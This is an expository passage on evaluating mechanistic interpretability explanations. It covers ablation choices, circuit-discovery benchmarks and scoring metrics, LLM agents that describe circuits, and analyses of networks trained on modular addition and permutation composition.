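Mean ablation of single components largely confirms the circuits, but zero ablation does not. In the brackets model, zeroing one component outside the circuit changed every output. In the spam model, zeroing the circuit's own components changed no outputs, while zeroing one outside it changed 10% of them. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

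Some of these effects may have a harmless explanation. The strictness loss requires only that the output stay correct when outside components are swapped, so those components can still write something. Suppose one of them always adds 0.4 and the rest of the network subtracts it. Swapping or mean-ablating the component makes no difference because its value is the same for every input. Zeroing it puts the output off by 0.4, even though the component carries no information about the input. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with large effects did vary little, but there were exceptions whose role they could not explain.

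Components that always write the same value cannot explain the last column, because each already equals its own average and mean ablation would leave it unchanged, however many are ablated together. Some components outside the circuit must therefore vary, and their combined variation affects the output even when each one has little effect alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components at once puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. This may be true, but known mechanisms were supposed to remove this uncertainty, which also makes ablations hard to interpret in ordinary models.

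In the clearest case, the `frac_prevs` model, the circuit does not do the task by the usual standard of faithfulness. When everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, none of the model's answers was within 0.05 of the correct one. Accuracy rises to 84.1% if errors of up to 0.25 are accepted, but that tolerance would count 1/2 as correct when the answer is 3/4. The Tracr model for the same program does not have this problem because its weights contain only what the program needs.

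Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness loss for the models they added later. The original version swapped one outside component at a time, which allows backup behaviour, where other components take over when one is disturbed. To address this, the new version includes each outside component in the swap with a probability of 50%. Training therefore often disturbs several components at once, although it still does not cover every combination.

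Strict training leaves some details open even when every test succeeds. It specifies which attention head carries out a step, but not how the head divides the computation between its queries and keys on one side and its values on the other. In the IOI model, the design assigns each step only to a layer, not to a specific head. Strict training also doesn't specify the encoding. A head might store `is_x` as 0 and 1, as 5 and −5, or in a direction spread over many dimensions. A researcher who claims to have found a particular encoding in such a head can't check the claim against the design, but could do so with a compiled model.

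## How explanations are scored against a known mechanism

A mechanistic explanation identifies the components involved and describes what each one does. Researchers score these two parts separately. In InterpBench's trained `frac_prevs` model, the first task, called localisation, is to find the MLP layer and the attention head that the design uses. The second is to explain that the MLP layer marks every "x" and that the head averages the marks. Most automated methods attempt only localisation.

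### Scoring a ranking of edges

Localisation methods often look for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. A list of edges distinguishes circuits that contain the same components but connect them differently.

Many methods score every edge by how important it seems, and researchers then decide how many of the top edges to keep. Keeping more edges captures more true ones but also more false ones. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, so it doesn't depend on this choice. It is the fraction of all pairs of one true and one false edge in which the true edge ranks higher.

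Suppose a model has eight edges, three of which belong to the designed circuit, and a method ranks these three 1st, 2nd and 5th. Pairing each circuit edge with each of the five non-circuit edges gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The circuit edges in 1st and 2nd place each rank above all five non-circuit edges, and the one in 5th place ranks above three. The method therefore orders 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

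The name stands for the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept as the cut-off moves down the ranking. In the example, a cut-off after the top two edges keeps two thirds of the true edges and no false ones. A cut-off after the top five keeps all the true edges but also two of the five false ones. The area under the curve is again 13/15.

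A method can have a high AUROC and still produce a poor circuit if true edges are rare. In a model with 3 true edges and 1,000 false ones, a method could rank 50 false edges above all the true ones and still score 0.95. Including the whole circuit would then require keeping 53 edges, 50 of them false.

### How four methods choose edges

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a tool for finding circuits, in 2023. It works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on each edge with its value from another input and measuring how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge. This is slow in large models because every edge needs its own test.

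Subnetwork probing instead learns which components to keep. It gives each component an adjustable number that sets how much of its activation gets through. Gradient descent tunes these numbers to preserve the model's behaviour, with a penalty for each component it keeps. A second version does the same for edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing the signal on every edge at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the signal starts to change:

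estimated effect = (signal on the other input − signal on this input) × gradient

The estimate is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate as the signal changes. Suppose the output is ReLU(s − 1), where the signal s is 0 on this input and 3 on the other. Replacing the signal raises the output from 0 to 2. But a slightly larger signal than 0 would still give an output of 0, so the gradient at s = 0 is zero and EAP estimates that the edge has no effect.

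EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. At signals of 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the estimated effect is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true value of 2.

### The 2024 comparison on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues tested these methods on InterpBench's 16 main models. ACDC and subnetwork probing don't produce a single ranking, so the researchers ran them with many thresholds and penalties and drew the ROC curve from the resulting circuits.

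ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that selects components (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC's results is higher than one from subnetwork probing's about 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two methods, but they tested only a few tasks and relied mostly on published circuits. Ordinary EAP did poorly.

The tests found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That slightly overstates the result, because a comparison on 16 models can easily miss a moderate difference. On one model, every method except ordinary EAP beat ACDC.

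Part of ACDC's lead on these 16 InterpBench models may also come from how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients, possibly because strict training had continued until they passed every intervention on the validation data. Small gradients would put subnetwork probing and EAP at a disadvantage because, unlike ACDC, they rely on gradients.

### MIB and the current standing

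Most of *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. Its localisation track therefore scores circuits mainly by faithfulness. The researchers first measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer that would be right for the other input. They do this for the circuit, for the full model and for the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

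If these preferences are 2 for the circuit, 3 for the full model and −1 with everything ablated, the faithfulness is 3/4. *MIB* calculates faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarises the results in two scores. The first increases with faithfulness, while the second, circuit-model distance (CMD), measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so lower is better. A circuit that leaves out components that harm the model's performance can do better than the full model. Its faithfulness might then be 1.2, which improves the first score but worsens CMD.

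*MIB* also includes one model with a known circuit, a small transformer trained in the style of InterpBench to perform IOI. Knowing the circuit let the researchers calculate AUROC, which the table compares with CMD for the same task in two ordinary models.

| Method | AUROC, known IOI circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
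| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact test of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

EAP-IG does well on both measures, but the measures often disagree about other methods. The information flow routes method compares what one component writes with what the next one reads, without intervening on the model. It ranked the edges of the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG did, but its circuits in the ordinary models were far less faithful.

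EAP shows a similar reversal. It ranked the known edges slightly better with mean ablation than with values from another input, but mean ablation gave its circuits in GPT-2 small a much higher CMD. *MIB* suggests a likely reason: the faithfulness test also replaces activations with values from another input, so it favours methods that search in the same way. Scoring by AUROC doesn't require a choice of ablation, which is one advantage of having a known circuit.

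The exact test measures the effect of replacing each edge instead of estimating it. It gave the lowest CMD in GPT-2 small but ranked the known circuit worse than chance. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, so it can miss edges that matter only in combination. Results from a single model aren't enough to establish which method is best. Random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

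A second track in *MIB* tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable. It proposes a procedure, such as adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and calculates interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For example, if the base input is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which does not, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

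Distributed alignment search performed best overall. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions, its IIA averaged 76% across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 63% for selecting individual activations and 54% for selecting SAE latents. Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because it learns its directions from the proposed variable, whereas the SAEs were trained without it.

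No method found the carry convincingly. Results for Gemma were at chance, and the best result for any layer of Llama-3.1 8B was 65%. *MIB* suggests that these models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form the methods can't detect. Without a known mechanism, a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong. In a network compiled to carry the one, the same score would count against the method.

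The organisers opened both tracks to outside researchers, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results. For localisation, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effect on the model was unstable. For finding variables, methods that could learn nonlinear encodings improved results substantially. The localisation entries were scored by faithfulness at different circuit sizes, so the gains do not show that any entry came closer to a known correct circuit.

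### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness both to search for a circuit and to evaluate the result. If the wrong circuits score higher, a better search will not help. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits (IOI, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms).

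For each circuit, the researchers made up to 180 edited copies by replacing some of its edges with the same number from elsewhere in the model. For acronyms, they exchanged attention heads instead. The edits ranged from one edge to 75% of the circuit. All the circuits in a comparison were the same size, so none could score higher simply by keeping more of the model.

Geng and colleagues measured each circuit in two ways. Its faithfulness, F, is how closely its output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts when everything outside it is ablated. Its held-out agreement, Q, is how often it gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always with resample ablation. For the task with years, Q instead counts answers that are later than the starting year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the better one, B, has the higher agreement but the worse one, W, has the higher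 faithfulness:

Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

For example, B might match the full model's answer on 96 of 100 prompts and W on 91, while W's probabilities are closer on average. Some disagreement between the two measures is unavoidable, because a tiny shift in probability can change the answer when two options are almost tied, and a large shift may not change it when the model is confident. The important questions are how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score matches fewer of the model's answers, and how many fewer it matches.

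The researchers also ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and the edge version of subnetwork probing 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, followed by the median loss of held-out agreement in those pairs. The rates for edited circuits combine the paper's counts for the individual tasks.

| Circuits compared | F with resample ablation | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
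|---|---|---|---|
| Edited copies of published circuits | 5.7%, 1.00 points | 15.5%, 3.00 points | 32.1%, 14.11 points |
| Edited copies of InterpBench circuits | 3.1%, 0.52 points | 6.0%, 1.54 points | 33.2%, 13.67 points |
| Search results for the tasks with published circuits | 18.0%, 0.67 points | 27.6%, 1.00 points | 41.2%, 1.67 points |
| Search results for InterpBench tasks | 8.7%, 0.11 points | 12.0%, 0.33 points | 28.9%, 0.37 points |

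With resample ablation, half of the mistakes lead to a loss of one percentage point or less. Choosing by faithfulness often gives the wrong one of two nearly equal circuits, which is a small problem for anyone who only wants a circuit that reproduces the model's answers. But among the edited copies of published circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs lead to a loss of at least five points.

Zero ablation is much worse. It misranked about a third of the pairs of edited circuits, and half of those mistakes led to a loss of around 14 points or more. The losses were far smaller among the circuits the search methods found, probably because those circuits were closer in quality. A bad score may therefore do less harm in real searches than the edited circuits suggest, but only if the search has already produced good candidates.

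In one InterpBench model, the designed circuit matched the full model's answers 99.9% of the time. Agreement averaged only 10.8% across 30 copies of the circuit with 75% of their edges replaced. Yet faithfulness measured with zero ablation misranked the designed circuit against all 30 copies. InterpBench models may be especially sensitive to zero ablation because of how they are trained, but faithfulness with zero ablation also misranked more than half of the pairs for the task with years in GPT-2 small.

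Changing the formula for faithfulness didn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues tried two other common scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities. In about 3% of the comparisons between edited circuits, the worse circuit scored better on all three, so even agreement among the scores doesn't guarantee that a circuit is better.

### The restoration test

Geng and colleagues suspect that the ablation itself causes many of these errors, an effect they call context distortion. The replacement values give the remaining components misleading inputs, as in the spoofing that Li and Janson measured. A circuit can then score well because it handles these inputs well, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

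To test the idea, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In each pair, one circuit was better by at least 0.5 points, but the worse one scored better on faithfulness on both sets of prompts. They then restored to both circuits some of the signals that the full model would have supplied, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and checked whether the better circuit now scored better on faithfulness. They counted a success only if the same selection also worked on the held-out prompts.

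This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred with resample ablation, so activations from real inputs can evidently disrupt a circuit too. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, and these were often just the signals that one component receives.

The small restorations are the best evidence for context distortion because they left most of the ablation in place. Larger ones are harder to interpret. Restoring 80% of the groups got much of the full model working again, and the restored signals could supply information the circuit would not have computed by itself. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits. They also chose pairs with persistent errors, so the 96% success rate does not apply to misranked pairs in general.

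### Better agreement is not a closer match

Geng and colleagues call a circuit "better" if it has higher held-out agreement with the full model, even if another circuit is closer to the design. They say that a circuit can match the full model's answers without recovering its mechanism, but defend the measure because agreement generally falls as they replace more of a known circuit. In one InterpBench model, however, agreement barely distinguished the designed circuit from copies with 75% of their edges replaced. The designed circuit matched the full model's answers 97.3% of the time, and the copies matched them 90.2% of the time.

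Held-out agreement can rank a found circuit above the true one. In another InterpBench model, the designed circuit reached 97.8% agreement, while the circuits from EAP-IG reached 100%. Those circuits give different answers from the designed circuit, so they must differ from it, but they count as better in the study. Among the published circuits, the one for Python documentation agreed with its model only 34% of the time, so it was a poor standard for comparison.

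Held-out agreement also depends on resample ablation, which the restoration test showed can distort a circuit's behaviour. The study therefore found that two reasonable measures of a circuit often disagree, and that the choice of ablation strongly affects how often they do. It didn't measure how often the circuit with fewer of the designed edges gets the higher faithfulness score. Researchers could check this with the InterpBench models.

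Such a check would first require deciding which edges count as true. InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit and lists the edges between them, but a component's output can also reach other parts of the model. When Geng and colleagues kept only the listed edges, the circuit could lose some of what its components normally contribute. They therefore kept every edge that leaves a component in the circuit, which in one model increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. The choice also affects AUROC, because if only the 30 listed edges count as true, a method scores lower for ranking any of the other 557 highly.

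### Scoring descriptions of components

Scoring what an explanation says about each component is harder, because two people can describe the same step in different words. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, created AgenticInterpBench to test whether language models can write such descriptions. It contains 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total. For each component, the researchers identified the line of the RASP program it implements and wrote down what it does.

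Each component also has one of five tags. In `frac_prevs`, the MLP layer that detects "x" is tagged as an indicator, and the head that averages the results is tagged as an aggregator. Tags are easy to score but reveal little about what a component does. Because 72 of the 163 components are mappers, someone who always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes and runs code to inspect the activations, forms a hypothesis about what the component does, and tests it with an intervention. If the test contradicts the hypothesis, the agent forms a new one, up to three in total. Finally, it assigns the tags and describes the whole task.

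Two language models graded each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the benchmark used the lower of the two grades. On a sample of ten circuits, these grades agreed well with human ratings.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Description quality | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
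| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Tag scores can make an agent's explanations look better than they are. Qwen-3-Coder, the weakest model, chose the right tag for two thirds of the components, but its descriptions scored only 0.25. Even the best descriptions scored only 0.59, although the circuits have fewer than two components on average and the agent didn't have to find them.

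Human raters judged almost all of the sampled hypotheses from the three stronger models to be fully supported by what the agent had observed. More of the problems arose in testing. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed, often because it confused array dimensions or misused the software library. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code nearly always ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis. In one run on the spam model, the agent claimed that a component combines information from earlier tokens, but its test could show only that the component matters for detecting spam.

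Testing nevertheless raised the scores only modestly. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Claude's description quality fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.45. An agent can get most of the available points by guessing well, because the grades depend on whether a description is right, not on how the agent arrived at it.

Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, described the overall task of 31 of the circuits as accurately as HyVE did with the same language model. But it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of them. It relied on observation for another 12, and worked out the other 4 from the examples without loading the network. Someone who sees that (2, 4, 6) becomes (6, 12, 18) can guess that the network multiplies each number by the length of the list. A correct description of such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent can explain a network.

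### Memorised circuits

An agent can also score well by remembering the answer. Papers about the IOI circuit describe which heads in GPT-2 small copy the name and which detect the repeated one, and a language model may have read them during training. It could then repeat the published description of a head without running any useful experiments. Khan and colleagues cite Haklay and colleagues (2026), who found that comparing agents' explanations with published ones is vulnerable to this kind of memorisation. If part of the published account is wrong, an agent that repeats that part still gets full marks for it.

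Khan and colleagues excluded InterpBench's IOI models for this reason. The other circuits are much less well known, and an agent would have to recognise which program a network runs before it could recall anything useful. Some risk remains because InterpBench's programs and models have been public since 2024.

The researchers tested HyVE on a learned mechanism, a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The paper describing this circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models they tested, so those models are unlikely to have memorised it. The circuit has ten components, some of which look important but make little difference when ablated. Three people rated each description.

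| Model running HyVE | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on AgenticInterpBench but got seven of the ten components wrong here. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the logit lens could decode the answer from it. Claude and GPT-5.4 generally recognised which of these components the model did not need.

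Nobody designed the Llama circuit, so Khan and colleagues had to work out the reference descriptions with targeted interventions. Claude's eight correct descriptions match the conclusions of human researchers with similar tools.

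## When the rule is known but the mechanism is learned

Explanations of Llama-3-8B's circuits are hard to check because nobody can write down the full rule the model follows. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on a task with an exact rule and few enough inputs to test them all. But training still determines the procedure the network uses, and researchers have proposed more than one explanation of that procedure for each of two such tasks, modular addition and combining permutations.

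### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number p, so with p = 7, 3 + 5 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

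Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. With p = 7, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

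cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The first gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78, which are the cosine and sine for 1. The output layer then gives every candidate answer c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/7). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The network uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k steps apart instead of one, and the score becomes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7). For 3 + 5, two circles give these scores:

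| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer scores highest on every circle, but its closest rivals differ from circle to circle, so adding the scores increases its lead over the best rival from 0.38 to 1.60. Using several circles matters more when p is larger. For p = 113, a single circle with k = 1 would give a lead of only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

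They gave four kinds of evidence. The embeddings, attention weights, neurons and logits all varied periodically with the inputs, and almost all of the structure in the embeddings was at six frequencies, including the five that the network used. The map from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(2πk(a + b)/113) or the corresponding sine explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

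The last kind of evidence came from ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

These results leave little doubt that the network computes with the five frequencies. There is less evidence for how it multiplies cosines and sines, which a ReLU neuron can't do directly. A formula can fit a neuron's activations without explaining how the weights produce them. Yip and colleagues addressed this gap in 2024, finding that the ReLU neurons can be understood as approximating an integral by a sum.

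### The same circle, another procedure

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure the Clock and showed that similar networks can use a different one. The researchers trained two one-layer transformers on modular addition with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights, so that its attention could add the two inputs but not multiply them. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the one with constant attention then followed a procedure the researchers named the Pizza.

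The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. With p = 7, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies on the line through the centre and 4. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7 lie on the same line, some of them on the opposite side of the centre. To find the answer, the network only has to identify the line, whichever side the midpoint is on. This requires something like an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

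Midpoints near the centre are a problem because all the lines meet there. The Pizza's scores are therefore lower for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle:

Clock score = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza score = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Four pairs that add up to 1 when p = 7 show the difference, again with k = 1.

| Pair | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
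|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Both procedures still give the right answer every time, because the extra factor lowers the scores of all the candidates in the same proportion.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the two algorithms. First, they divided the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, a − b, by its variation over all pairs. This ratio would be 0 in a perfect Pizza, where the difference alone determines the score. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. Second, they measured how a small change to each input's embedding would affect the logits. The Pizza adds the embeddings first, so a change to either should have the same effect. The two effects had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the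 network with constant attention and 0.33 in the other.

In a further test, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to 32.8% when only one circle was left in its embeddings, and it failed completely for certain differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle compensates for the others' weaknesses. The network also had three extra circles that on their own gave the right answer for only 16.7% of the input pairs. A neat circle in the embeddings therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

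Much of the earlier evidence for the Clock would look similar in a Pizza network, which also has circles and a few important frequencies. Even the fit to the logits can mislead. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza's formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock's formula still explained about 75%, which might look like a success on its own.

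The wrong formula does so well because the two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. This factor averages 2/π, or about 0.64, and its square averages 1/2, so the best multiple of the Clock's formula explains (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 0.81 of the variance in a perfect Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same figure for artificial Pizza data, and also for the Pizza's formula fitted to artificial Clock data. To rule out the Pizza in its own networks, the paper adds the Pizza's terms to the Clock's and measures how much more variance this explains. The increase is at most 0.0012, about what noise would produce, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza data.

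Nanda and colleagues' result still held after the discovery of the Pizza, since their network had ordinary attention and Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a network of that kind. But the discovery showed that networks with the same task and similar embeddings can use different procedures. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one procedure to the other, and some networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but the circle is only the first step, which the Clock and the Pizza share. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether they add angles, as the Clock does, or vectors, as the Pizza does.

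### Two accounts of combining permutations

The second task led to a dispute about networks with the same design and training. A permutation is a way of rearranging items, and five items have 120 permutations. The network receives two of these and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying the two in sequence. The set of permutations is called a group, and the operation is called group composition. Modular addition is a simpler example of group composition, in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter.

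Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks with representation theory, which represents each member of a group as a matrix. The product of two permutations' matrices must equal the matrix of the combined permutation. In the simplest useful example, each matrix is a single number, 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for those made of an odd number. Two odd permutations combine into an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1.

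On this account, a network looks up matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

trace(matrix of a × matrix of b × inverse matrix of c)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. When c is the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the Clock is a special case.

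In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed most closely, the even-or-odd representation and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the product of the standard matrices from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing what they treated as noise did not raise it. Networks trained from 50 random starting points learned different sets of representations, so an explanation of one network did not apply in detail to the next.

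The account was weak in the middle, where the matrix product explained only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons assigned to the standard representation. The separate matrices of a and b explained 76.7%, and none of these matrices explained the remaining 12%. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that this remainder was a side effect of multiplying with ReLUs, but did not work out how the neurons did the multiplication.

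Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct values from each input. These values corresponded to cosets, which are sets of permutations that share some property, such as all the permutations that move item 1 to place 5.

A neuron can check whether the combined permutation belongs to this set without multiplying any matrices. Suppose it assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. The first permutation moves item 1 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5. The neuron takes the number for the place whose contents the second permutation moves to place 5, then subtracts the number for the place where the first permutation put item 1. The result is 2 − 2 = 0, so item 1 ends up in place 5. If the first permutation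 had put item 1 in place 4, the result would be 2 − (−2) = 4. Any nonzero result means that item 1 does not reach place 5, and the output layer favours the candidates that put it elsewhere. With neurons for all 25 combinations of item and place, the network can identify the right permutation.

Both accounts predict nearly the same logits, which is why Chughtai and colleagues' fit does not show which is correct. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of items that c and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. If they agree on three items, the trace is 2 and the number of shared cosets is 3. If c is the right answer, the trace is 4 and the number of shared cosets is 5. Both measures therefore rank the candidates in the same order.

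Stander and colleagues therefore tested the steps inside the network. They intervened on 128 networks trained on permutations of five items and compared the results with what their account predicted.

| Change to the network | Average accuracy | Why the coset account predicts this |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | The two inputs need different cosets |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | The values no longer cancel |
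| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | They still cancel |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | Only the difference between zero and non-zero matters |

The last result was the most informative, because replacing a trained network's nonlinear function would not normally improve it, and the matrix account gave no reason to expect that it would. Stander and colleagues also found no sign that the neurons multiplied matrices, except in the even-or-odd case, where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that they had completely reverse-engineered the networks, but testing that claim required a different kind of check.

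### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judged explanations of a network by whether they help prove something about it. A small network's accuracy can be established by running it on every input. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to guarantee a similar accuracy with much less computation, without checking every input.

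They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the input 20, 23, 5, 22, the head puts about 76% of its weight on 23, 22% on 22 and 2% on 20, so 23 gets the largest boost.

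A program takes the network's weights and uses the explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy. The method must be sound, which means the calculated minimum is never above the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. A false explanation can only lead to a weak guarantee. The program assumes that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover lowers accuracy as much as possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation because it replaces the unexplained part with the worst possible values instead of zero or an average.

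Running a network on all inputs means trying 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. The explanation makes most of these runs unnecessary. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters and each number contributes separately, the program only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Another proof uses more of the explanation and needs less computation, because it doesn't check even these sequences one by one.

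| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This is good evidence that the explanation captures most of what these networks do. The proof with the fewest operations guarantees a much lower accuracy, because the weights also contain small irregularities that the explanation treats as noise. These have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all favour the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues see the build-up of such errors from one component to the next as a key obstacle to using the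 method.

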